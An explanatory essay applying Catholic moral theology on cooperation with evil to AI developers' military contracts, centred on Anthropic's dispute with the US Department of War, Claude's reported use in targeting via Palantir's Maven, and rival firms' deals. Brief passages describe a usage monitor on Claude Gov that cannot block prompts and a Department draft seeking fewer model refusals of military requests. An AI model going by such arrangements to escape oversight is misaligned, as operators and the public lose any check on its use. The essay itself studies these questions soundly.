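# When an AI System's Assistance Makes Its Developer Complicit in Wrongdoing

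## What does it mean to cooperate in another's wrongdoing?

A person can share the blame for a wrong that somebody else commits. Philosophers and lawyers usually call this complicity. Catholic moral theologians call the wider problem "cooperation with evil", and since the seventeenth century they have developed a detailed method for deciding when it is wrong to help a wrongdoer. The method is a form of casuistry, which means reasoning about a new case by comparing it with settled cases and noting which differences matter. Below, the *wrongdoer* is the person or body that commits the wrong act (called the "principal agent" in older manuals), and the *cooperator* is someone whose own act helps. Theologians have applied the method to nurses, taxpayers and shopkeepers. The same questions now arise for companies whose AI models assist governments and armed forces.

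### The servant and the ladder

In the best-known case in the tradition, a servant offers his shoulders for his master to stand on so that the master can climb through a window to rape a young woman. At other times he carries the ladder or opens the gate. He knows what his master intends and may well hate it, but he is afraid of what will happen to him if he refuses.

Some casuists of the period were lenient toward servants in this position. Blaise Pascal described their teaching in *Letter VI* (April 1656), one of his satires on the Jesuits. In it, a Jesuit lists the services that a servant may perform for a dissolute master with a clear conscience: carrying letters and presents, opening doors and windows, helping him up to the window, and holding the ladder. Only holding the ladder requires a heavier threat than usual, because entering by the window injures the owner of the house. The Jesuit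 then cites a Father Bauny, who taught that confessors could not absolve valets who consented to their masters' sins but could absolve valets who ran the same errands purely for the money. Pascal chose his quotations to make the Jesuits look ridiculous, so the letter is fair evidence that some casuists taught this but poor evidence of what most taught.

In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned a list of propositions that he judged too lax. Number 51, in the English version in Denzinger's *Source of Catholic Dogma*, is that the servant does not commit a mortal sin (one grave enough to cut a person off from God) if he helps his master "through fear of considerable damage", such as ill-treatment by the master, savage looks or expulsion from the house.

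The pope condemned the whole list as "at least as scandalous and in practice pernicious" but gave no separate argument against number 51, so later readers have had to supply one. Part of the argument is clear, since the proposition weighs a rape against harms as slight as an angry look. Losing his place might have ruined a servant, but even that is a small harm compared with the one he is helping to commit. The Jesuit philosopher Kevin Flannery goes further in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*. He takes the mention of mortal sin to suggest that the pope considered the servant's help a kind of act that no reason can ever excuse. The text does not require this reading, because someone can deny that a beating or a dismissal excuses the servant without deciding whether a threat to his life would.

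### Formal and material cooperation

Most later writers start from the definition given by the Italian priest Alphonsus Liguori (1696–1787). Liguori wrote that cooperation is *formal* when it "concurs in the bad will of the other", and that it is then always sinful. It is *material* when it concurs only in the other's bad action, apart from the cooperator's intention, and it can then be permissible. The American theologian Germain Grisez, in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing* (1997), finds three conditions for permissible material cooperation in Liguori's text. The cooperator's act must be good or indifferent in itself, he must have a just reason for it, and that reason must be proportionate to both the gravity of the wrong and the closeness of the help.

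Grisez describes two police officers ordered to keep anti-abortion campaigners from talking to women on their way into a clinic. George has invested in the clinic and wants the abortions to go ahead. Jane opposes abortion and obeys only because she fears for her job. They behave the same way, but Grisez counts George's cooperation as formal and Jane's as material. Many of the textbook cases are about abortion, but a reader who does not think abortion wrong can still follow them, because the method starts from a judgement, made elsewhere, that an act is wrong and is used to work out what that implies for the helper.

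Liguori's phrase about the "bad will" is hard to interpret. Many writers take it to mean sharing the wrongdoer's intention. Flannery objects that Liguori also counted as formal cooperation the help of a servant who, in grave fear, carries love letters to his master's concubine, though the servant need not want what his master wants. On Flannery's reading, an act can concur in a bad will by making sense only as part of the wrongdoer's plan. Yet Liguori wrote elsewhere that holding a ladder or opening a strongbox for a thief is an indifferent act, because it could serve a good or bad end, and one could argue the same about delivering a letter. Liguori came to agree with Thomas Aquinas that no voluntary act is really indifferent, but he never revised the passages that relied on the idea, which Flannery attributes to his being busy.

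Modern writers deal with the difficulty through *implicit* formal cooperation, meaning help that makes sense only if the helper has adopted the wrongful plan, whatever the helper says about it. Bioethics in Brief's *Cooperation with Evil*, a guide from a British Catholic bioethics centre, gives the example of a midwife who assists at an abortion and tells herself that she is only passing instruments and keeping her job. But she passes the right instrument at the right moment so that the doctor can do the abortion, and so she intends, however reluctantly, to enable it. Many cases are borderline, and Grisez has worked through many of them, as has Helen Watt in *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?*.

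*Evangelium vitae* (John Paul II, 1995), a papal letter on the protection of human life, gives the modern official statement in paragraph 74. It holds that formal cooperation is never permissible and defines it as either sharing the wrongdoer's immoral intention or taking an action that "either by its very nature or by the form it takes" in the situation amounts to direct participation in an act against innocent human life. So a person can cooperate formally through what he does, without hoping for the result. John Paul II added that neither respect for other people's freedom nor a civil law that permits or even requires the act can justify such help. He was writing about abortion and euthanasia, and the definition also applies directly to the deliberate killing of civilians, but theologians have to stretch it a little to cover theft or fraud.

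### Six questions

When the help is not formal, the casuist must still decide whether it is justified. Writers order the considerations differently, but they can be set out as six questions.

| Question | What the casuist looks for | What the answer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the assisted act wrong? | A wrong by someone else, whether or not that person sees it as wrong | If there is none, there is nothing to cooperate in |
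| 2. Does the helper intend it? | Formal or material cooperation | Formal cooperation is always forbidden |
| 3. How close is the help? | Immediate or mediate; proximate or remote | Closer help needs a stronger reason |
| 4. Is it indispensable? | Necessary or contingent cooperation | If refusing would stop the wrong, the case for refusing is stronger |
| 5. Is there a proportionate reason? | A good gained or a harm avoided, weighty enough for the case | Without one, material cooperation is wrong |
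| 6. Does it give scandal? | Whether the example will lead others into wrong | Scandal can rule out help that would otherwise pass |

In the third row, help is *immediate* when the helper joins in the wrong act itself and *mediate* when he supplies or prepares something for it. *Cooperation with Past Evil?* (Mominee and Bellocq, 2023) uses the example of a burglar. Someone who helps him load the jewels into his bag gives immediate help, and someone who gives him the keys to the house gives mediate help. The paper also quotes a test from the theologian Livio Melina, in which help is mediate if there is a break between the two acts, so that the wrongdoer must make a further decision before the wrong takes place. *Proximate* and *remote* mark positions on a scale. A merchant who sells wine to a man who will get drunk on it is fairly near the drunkenness, and the woman who stocks the shelves,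 the lorry driver and the grape-picker are progressively further off. If the merchant uncorks the bottle and hands it over to be drunk on the spot, Mominee and Bellocq call his help immediate. Physical distance does not matter. Bioethics in Brief describes an arms supplier to a government that habitually fights unjust wars as close "in terms of process", even from another part of the world.

Kissell's *Cooperation With Evil* (1995) distinguishes closeness from necessity, the fourth question, with which it is easily confused. Necessity is how far the wrong depends on the helper, such as how indispensable a gun seller is to a murder. Closeness is how much the helper's act resembles the wrongdoer's. A hospital's electricity supplier may be indispensable to every operation yet remote from all of them. Writers disagree about how much necessity should count. Grisez holds that there is a stronger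 reason to refuse when refusing would probably prevent the wrong. *Avoiding Cooperation with Evil*, from the American clergy magazine *Homiletic & Pastoral Review*, gives necessity little weight, arguing that a cleaner in an operating theatre is not justified merely because the surgeon could manage without her. These positions are closer than they sound, since the prospect of stopping a wrong can be a reason to refuse even if the lack of that prospect does not by itself make helping permissible.

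The fifth question decides most cases but is the least precise. A *proportionate reason* is a good, or an avoided harm, weighty enough to justify material cooperation. HPR compares two assistants in a shop that sells pornography, a student earning money for college and a father of six who can barely pay the rent. The father may be justified in working there even if the student is not, and in both cases it matters whether another job is available. *Duress*, a threat of harm for refusing, also falls under this question. It doesn't imply that the helper is necessary, since a wrongdoer may threaten someone he could easily replace.

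Grisez denies that anyone can do this weighing by arithmetic, because a family's income and a stranger's injury have no common unit. He asks the cooperator to set out the reasons for and against and judge which set is stronger. He counts the effect of cooperating on the cooperator among the reasons against. In his example, a secretary types letters that sometimes contain lies, which may be acceptable. She begins to cooperate formally when she suggests a change of wording that makes a lie more believable. By the time she learns that the firm is a front for a criminal syndicate, she has had several pay rises and finds it hard to leave.

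In moral theology, *scandal* means conduct that leads other people into wrong. Cathleen Kaveny, a professor of theology and law, describes it in a 2007 Commonweal article on cooperation as making people think that wrong behaviour might be all right. Scandal and cooperation are separate faults, but one act can involve both. Grisez imagines trainee doctors who give in to pressure and assist at procedures they think immoral. Even if the threat to their careers would otherwise justify assisting, colleagues who could have refused with little to lose may follow their example, and Grisez thinks that this alone might oblige the trainees to refuse.

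### A taxi driver outside a bank

In *Does the Principle of Cooperation in Wrongdoing Work When Assessing Economic Complicity?*, Farrell (2019) describes two getaway drivers. One belongs to the gang, and Farrell treats him as one of the robbers, so the doctrine of cooperation does not apply to him. The other is a taxi driver who has dropped customers at a bank and is waiting for them when they run out with guns and a sack and tell him to drive.

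The first question is easy to answer because armed robbery is wrong. If the customers had only withdrawn their savings, there would have been no wrongdoing to cooperate in, even if they had looked nervous.

Whether the driver intends the wrong depends on why he drives the robbers away. If a robber is pointing a gun at him, he is trying to stay alive and only tolerates their escape. If they offer him a thousand dollars for a clean getaway and he accepts, their escape becomes his means of getting paid, and his help is formal even if he thinks robbery is a disgrace. Pay does not always have this effect, since he earned the metered fare to the bank whether or not his passengers went on to rob it.

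The drive to the bank was mediate help, because the robbers still had to decide to go in. The drive away is much closer to the wrongdoing, and a strict casuist might call it immediate, because carrying off the money is arguably part of the robbery, as loading the jewels is part of the burglary. The mechanic who serviced the taxi last month gave only remote help. Any taxi could have brought the robbers, but the drive away may be indispensable. With the police on their way, this may be the only car they can use, so a refusal might get them caught.

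That counts in favour of refusing, but the threat of being shot counts against it. Grisez, in *Living a Christian Life*, treats a locksmith who opens a safe at gunpoint as cooperating only materially. HPR similarly compares a bank teller who fills the sack at gunpoint with a man who lent the robber his shotgun. Her help is closer to the robbery than his, but she may have the better excuse. Fear of losing a fare would not give the driver a similar excuse. There is also little danger of scandal if the driver is forced at gunpoint, because nobody who sees his situation will conclude that robbery is acceptable. If he takes the thousand dollars and tells the other drivers about it, they may well conclude something of the kind.

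So the driver may drive the robbers away if they hold a gun to his head, even though his help is close and perhaps indispensable. He clearly may not do it for the thousand dollars, even without any weighing. The servant with the ladder is in the same position as the frightened driver, except that he faces a smaller threat and helps with a graver wrong, and both differences count against him. If the driver expected the robbers to murder a hostage afterward, even the threat to his own life might not justify driving them.

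### From servants to companies

Confessors worked out these rules for valets, but suppliers were part of the subject long before Liguori. Kissell traces it back to Tertullian, the early Christian writer, who told craftsmen who made idols that they mattered more to the pagan gods than the priests did. Grisez's everyday cases include grocers and letter carriers. These people sell an ordinary service to customers with all kinds of purposes, can foresee that some of those purposes are bad, and would lose something by refusing. A software company is in much the same position.

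Kaveny observes that the potential cooperators now include institutions, which raises the stakes. A hospital or charity that refuses to cooperate may have to close and leave vulnerable people without help, while one that cooperates closely for years may persuade the public that its objections were never sincere. Farrell applies the method to a car company whose executive orders engineers to fit devices that cheat emissions tests. A subordinate finds the order objectionable but carries it out to protect her career. Farrell judges her cooperation formal because she chooses the same wrong as the executive. The sales department also contributes, but its contribution is material because selling cars makes sense apart from the cheating.

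Some scholars doubt that the method fits markets or large organisations. In *The nature of material cooperation and moral complicity*, Barrera (2011) calls it the logical starting point for Christian ethicists who study how people inadvertently help others do wrong. But Farrell reports that Barrera finds it inadequate for harms that build up from countless small market transactions, and borrows from the philosopher Christopher Kutz to fill the gap. Farrell replies that the method is right to let some remote contributors off. Flannery thinks that a theory built around one cooperator and one wrongdoer fits corporate bodies badly and tends to leave out the victim.

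Both complaints have some merit, but neither makes the six questions useless. The change of scale also removes some of the servant's excuses. He could obey or refuse, whereas a company can usually negotiate terms, ask what the customer intends and withdraw later. A company also has a financial interest in the answer. The encyclopedia entry *Sin, Cooperation in* warns that personal interest can distort judgement in these cases, and recommends asking a prudent adviser, such as one's confessor.

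Secular philosophers, including Kutz, Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, discuss much of this subject under the term *complicity*. It helps to distinguish complicity from cooperation, although Bioethics in Brief treats the two words as expressing the same idea. Complicity is blameworthy involvement in another's wrong, and much cooperation is not blameworthy. For example, a letter carrier who delivers a pornographic magazine cooperates materially with its reader, but few people would call him complicit.

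Complicity also requires a wrong for the helper to be complicit in, so Kissell calls the complicit act "incomplete". In the Greek story, Aegisthus urges Clytemnestra to murder her husband Agamemnon, and nobody can explain what is wrong with his urging without mentioning the murder she commits or intends. The wrongdoer may sincerely believe that they are in the right. But if nobody does or intends a wrong, the helper cannot be complicit, though he may be negligent. A smoker who burns down a house by dropping a lit cigarette into a bin full of paper is to blame for his own carelessness, but he has not helped a wrongdoer. Kissell would extend the doctrine to some harms that wrong nobody, such as the harm a military doctor does by declaring a soldier fit to return to battle. That would blur the line between complicity and negligence, and the usual definitions do not go so far, since they all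 refer to another's wrongdoing.

An AI developer's help usually reaches the final user through other parties. The *developer* trains the model, an *integrator* builds it into a product, such as a program that sorts intelligence reports, and an *operator*, who may be a single analyst or a whole ministry, uses the product. Bioethics in Brief describes an older parallel, in which firms make parts with civilian uses and sell them through third parties to an arms manufacturer. By Melina's test, each further decision that someone else must make separates the first supplier more from the final act. But one company may be both developer and integrator, and a developer that adapts its model to one operator's task is closer to the result than one that sells the same general access to everyone. If an operator uses the product to attack civilians deliberately, the developer may have cooperated in a wrong.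 If the model mislabels a building and a careful operator strikes it in good faith, there may be no wrongdoer for the developer to have helped, and the charge against the developer is negligence.

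## What have AI developers supplied to armed forces?

Judges and journalists have described one full chain, from developer to integrator to operator. Anthropic trains a family of language models called Claude. Palantir, a data-analysis company, builds Claude into a targeting platform called Maven Smart System. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has used that platform in a war against Iran. OpenAI, Google and xAI also have agreements with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

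Court rulings and released contract documents are good evidence of what the companies promised and what they could control. Most of what the public knows about particular missions comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously, and it deserves less confidence.

### Anthropic's contract and its two exclusions

The fullest account of Anthropic's dealings with the Department is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side disputed. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into its work.

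Anthropic's usage policy was looser for the Department than for ordinary customers. It permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which the press usually calls fully autonomous weapons. The second exclusion did not apply when a person approved each strike, so the policy did not rule out target selection support, meaning software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for a person to approve.

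Anthropic could enforce these exclusions only through the contract. It could not see what the Department typed into Claude, and it could not alter a model or shut it down once the Department had it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

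Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address", so a use could be lawful and still objectionable. Only the surveillance argument is mainly about a wrong that the customer might do, since a supplier who refuses to sell an unreliable weapon is avoiding its own negligence. Amodei played down this difference. He presented both exclusions as following from how the models behave, and said that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Department's expertise.

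Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Department's other vendors would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Lin later remarked that these threats were hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential. *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (Axios, 2026) quotes an anonymous official as saying that the Department was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now". It also reports that Claude was then the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work.

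Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. He added that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

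Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He objected that Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law, that it had become hostile in the press, and that it had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Such a role would be a serious problem, since no army could wait for a supplier's permission in the middle of a battle. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought anything beyond the usage policy. Michael later traced the claim to a meeting in December 2025, at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders had told the Department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to an exclusion. That is less than a general right of approval, though the difference might matter little to an officer with minutes to act. The day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

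### The lawsuits

Anthropic went to court in both California and Washington on 9 March because the Department was relying on two statutes. In California, Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures and then, on 27 August, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She also held that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the first statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The Department could still choose another supplier.

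The Washington case, in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, concerned a separate exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April the judges refused to suspend it, and on 25 September they upheld it by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Department "had ample support" for finding a national security risk in the continued use of Claude, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

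On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

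As of the start of December 2026, the Department may keep Claude out of its systems, but the wider ban, which covered other agencies and contractors' unrelated business, has failed in court. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, described much the same division in April, after the first rulings. Contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere.

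The judges were deciding what the government may do to a supplier, so they did not have to decide whether mass surveillance or autonomous weapons would be wrong, or whether Anthropic would share the blame for them. Some of the outsiders who filed briefs for Anthropic, including a group of Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google, came closer to addressing those questions.

### How Claude reached targeting staff

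Anthropic supplied its model to the Department or a main contractor, and others used it. One such contractor was Palantir, which built Maven Smart System under a $1.3 billion contract. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026), Central Command's staff use Claude and other AI tools in Maven to generate targets, rank them by strategic importance and match weapons to them.

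Two official documents confirm that the military has used Anthropic's technology, but neither names an operation. According to the D.C. Circuit's April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the Department of War began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024. Michael's memorandum refers to Anthropic's technology in "our warfighting systems", under its contract with a main contractor.

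Fortune (2026) reported in February that the military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the raid on Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir how it had used the model, and Palantir told the Pentagon about the question. Lin described what appears to be the same episode without naming the country. In her account, an unnamed Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor on the use of Claude in an operation, and the records do not show whether the executive was worried about morality, legality or Claude's competence. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but Michael still listed Anthropic's question among his reasons for calling Anthropic a risk. A developer may therefore face consequences for asking its integrators what they do with its model.

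The reports on Iran also rely on anonymous sources. American forces began bombing on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command had used Claude in the campaign, including for "target identification". *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relays a similar account from CBS News. The word "despite" is a little misleading, because Trump had allowed six months for the phase-out, and Hegseth had said that Anthropic would keep providing its services during that time. Trump had also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Anthropic would have had trouble withdrawing that weekend even if it had wanted to, and it could not switch off the copies of Claude that the Department already held.

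Military staff told the Air Force Times that they thought Claude was better than the alternatives, and some were putting off removing it.

Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and reportedly 13,000 by 6 April. Those figures cover the whole campaign, and there is no public count of how many targets came from Maven or how many of those involved Claude.

### The school in Minab

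One of the places hit on 28 February was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Amnesty International put the dead at more than 150, including at least 120 children. Higher figures for the children are circulating and warrant caution. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* criticizes an answer in which Claude placed the school in Tehran and said 170 children were killed. In fact, many of the dead were teachers, other staff and parents.

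Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the missile that killed Iranian schoolchildren was probably an American-made Tomahawk. In March, Hegseth promised a thorough investigation. Four months after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the Pentagon's findings, according to the Associated Press' *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren 4 months ago* (2026).

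The best public explanation of the strike on the Minab school is that the military relied on an outdated file. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but the military's intelligence record had not been updated, and that the error then passed through the targeting process. This account is plausible, but it does not establish that AI caused the deaths. Officers could have made the same mistake with a paper file. Software may have passed the old record along faster than a person would have, made it look more reliable than it was, or played no part in targeting the school. Nobody has published evidence that shows which of these happened.

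If staff believed they were attacking a military site, the charge is negligence, as with the mislabelled building. But if commanders knew their records were unreliable and struck at that pace anyway, their recklessness might itself be a wrong that a supplier could be complicit in.

In June, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Amodei about the strike. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He also said that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because he thought the military had followed the principle that "a human makes the final decision".

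The Next Web objected that these statements are hard to reconcile, since someone who does not know how the military used a model cannot know whether the military followed a principle about its use. The objection is right about the particular strike. Amodei may only have meant that the policy allows target selection support with human approval, and that he had no reason to think anyone had skipped the approval. If so, he is probably correct, but he told the public what the policy permits and very little about what happened in Minab. His ignorance seems genuine, given the facts that Lin found undisputed, but it was also a foreseeable result of supplying a model on terms that gave Anthropic no view of its use.

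### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed

Three of Anthropic's competitors also signed agreements with the Department in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept, a news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (8 September 2026) quotes the terms that all four companies accepted.

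The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They would brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is going. They would also send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises (simulations of real situations) and forecast the risks of their products. In return, the Department could give them briefings on its missions and plans, and test data for its own uses. One stated aim was the "iterative refinement" of models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

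Helping a customer work out what its enemies are planning goes well beyond selling access to a finished product. The contracts do not show that every planned exchange took place, and a briefing on logistics is very different from a list of targets. But any developer that did carry out these exchanges would find it hard to claim that it had sold a general tool without knowing what it would be used for.

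Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies the military use of AI, told The Intercept that the papers cast doubt on the companies' "red lines". She pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed up to work on autonomous systems long before they spoke of limits on autonomous weapons. Her doubt has some basis, because "autonomous systems" could mean a drone that navigates by itself or a program that patches a network, but it would also cover a weapon.

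The agreements diverged in February 2026, when the Department wanted the models on its classified networks. OpenAI announced a deal hours after Anthropic missed its deadline. The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explained that OpenAI accepted use for "any lawful purpose" but said it could install technical guardrails to uphold its principles. OpenAI announced an amendment three days after the deal. It now says its signed agreement rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

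On paper, OpenAI's limits look close to the ones over which Anthropic lost its place. Amodei disagreed, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to employees. Outsiders cannot judge who is right, because the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the amended contract.

Under other, legible parts of the same contract, OpenAI will place engineers inside the military to help staff install and use its system, and it may send them to combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. Anthropic's known arrangement was more distant, with Palantir as the intermediary between its model and the targeting staff. The Intercept also received two documents in which the Department asked OpenAI to minimise how often its models refuse military requests. OpenAI and the Department replied that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract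 has no such provision. Since both parties agree on this, the drafts are evidence only of what the Department wanted.

Much less is known about Google and xAI. Google agreed to lead seminars on "responsible AI" and to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. xAI reached a deal for classified systems in the last week of February, just before Anthropic's deadline. The papers The Intercept obtained contain no oversight section for either company, but the government had yet to hand over their classified-network agreements, which may include one.

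In May the Department announced agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. The German broadcaster DW noted that Anthropic was not among them. An anonymous source told The Commercial Dispatch that the agreement with one company, which the source did not name, called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. A Pentagon official told the Miami Herald that some of the seven had active contracts and others were awaiting formal ones. That same week hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work, arguing that harmful uses could happen without their knowledge.

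The public has few other ways to check. In a March 2026 report, the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, found that information about whether military AI complies with the laws of war is often hidden from Congress. It added that the Pentagon had sharply cut its work on testing weapons and assessing risks to civilians.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

A developer has cut off a military customer at least once. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Sources in the unit said that officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes. Microsoft had said in May that a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

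Microsoft opened a new review after the Guardian's report. On 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records and did not read the customer's data. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry. The Israeli armed forces themselves built Lavender and Gospel, their best-known target-recommendation programs.

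Unlike Anthropic in its case, Microsoft was running the servers, so it had records to examine and services it could turn off. It still needed journalists to tell it where to look, which weakens any suggestion that hosting a service is enough to know what a customer does with it.

The table lists the publicly known terms. Hegseth's January order makes it likely that Google and xAI accepted the "any lawful use" wording, but any limits they set themselves are unknown.

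| Developer | What it supplied | Through whom | Limits on use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude since 2024; Claude Gov since March 2025; prototypes under the July 2025 agreement | Partner platforms, including Palantir's Maven | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare; enforceable only by contract | Terms in the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California; use in Venezuela and Iran from anonymous reports |
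| OpenAI | Prototypes from July 2025; models for classified networks and embedded engineers from February 2026 | Direct contract | Any lawful purpose, but no mass domestic surveillance, directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions | Redacted contract papers and a company statement in The Intercept |
| Google | Prototypes, briefings and seminars from July 2025; classified-network agreement by May 2026 | Direct contract | Not public | Contract papers in The Intercept; later agreement reported by DW |
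| xAI | Prototypes from July 2025; classified-network deal from February 2026 | Direct contract; later through SpaceX | Not public | Contract papers in The Intercept; classified deal reported by Fortune |
| Microsoft | Cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit, until September 2025 | Direct contract with Israel's defence ministry | No mass surveillance of civilians | Microsoft's own announcement; use in air strikes from anonymous sources in the Guardian |

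## When does a developer share the wrongdoer's intention?

To decide whether a company's help is formal cooperation, a casuist needs to know what the company was trying to achieve and how, as well as what it agreed in its contract to supply. In this tradition, people *intend* the goals they act for (their ends) and whatever they choose in order to reach those goals (their means). They merely *foresee* the other results they expect and accept.

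Suppose a developer sells a ministry a model that transcribes phone calls. The developer wants the fee, and earns it by producing accurate transcripts. It also expects that a few officials will use the transcripts to harass journalists. If the officials never did so, the developer would still have everything it wanted, so the harassment is a side effect. Asking whether the developer would still get what it wanted without the wrong is a rough test, but it settles many cases.

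A person can intend something without liking it. In *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing*, Grisez describes Christine, who runs a staffing agency and wants a contract with a large firm. The firm expects its temporary "hostesses" to provide sexual services, which disgusts her. She arranges for an escort service to supply the hostesses while her agency only passes on the bills, and the contract never mentions them. Grisez says that she cooperates formally, because she will lose the client unless the escort service does its part. A developer that leaves the wrongful part of a job to an integrator is in Christine's position if its deal depends on that part getting done.

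The philosopher Christopher Tollefsen, quoted in Thomistica's *The Dubious Guidance of the New Natural Law Theorists on "Formal Cooperation"*, holds that a helper can be certain that someone will misuse the help without sharing the bad intention. On his view, help counts as formal cooperation only if the helper gives it *for the sake of* enabling the wrong.

Some philosophers doubt that intention affects whether an act is right. Cavanaugh's *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect* describes how Elizabeth Anscombe thought the difference between intending and foreseeing harm was crucial to judging acts, while J. J. Thomson thought it helps us judge only the person acting. Thomson has a point, since people killed by a bomb lose as much whether their deaths were intended or only foreseen. But a casuist uses intention only to identify help that no reason can justify. Other help can still be wrong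 if there is no proportionate reason for it.

### Grisez's three kinds of formal cooperation

Grisez classifies the cases in *When Should One Cooperate with Those Who Are Doing Wrong?*, a part of *Living a Christian Life*.

Sometimes the helper wants the other person to do wrong. Grisez gives the example of a misguided counsellor who encourages someone to commit embarrassing sins, imagining that this will lead to spiritual growth. A developer would be doing the same if its sales staff persuaded a police ministry to track opposition politicians because they wanted a showcase for the product. Grisez later decided he had been wrong to count one kind of scandal, evidently this one, as formal cooperation, but the change of label does not make the sales staff's conduct any better.

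Sometimes the helper adopts part of the wrongdoer's plan, like a nurse who favours abortion and volunteers at a clinic so that women can get one. Similarly, a developer's founders might share a government's hostility to a minority and tune a model to find members of that minority in housing records so that officials can evict them. The two parties need not have the same motive. In Grisez's example, a gang boss burns down a rival's warehouse for revenge, using information from an employee who enjoys big fires, and both intend the fire. A developer that wanted combat data and an army that wanted to terrify a town could likewise both intend the same attack on the town.

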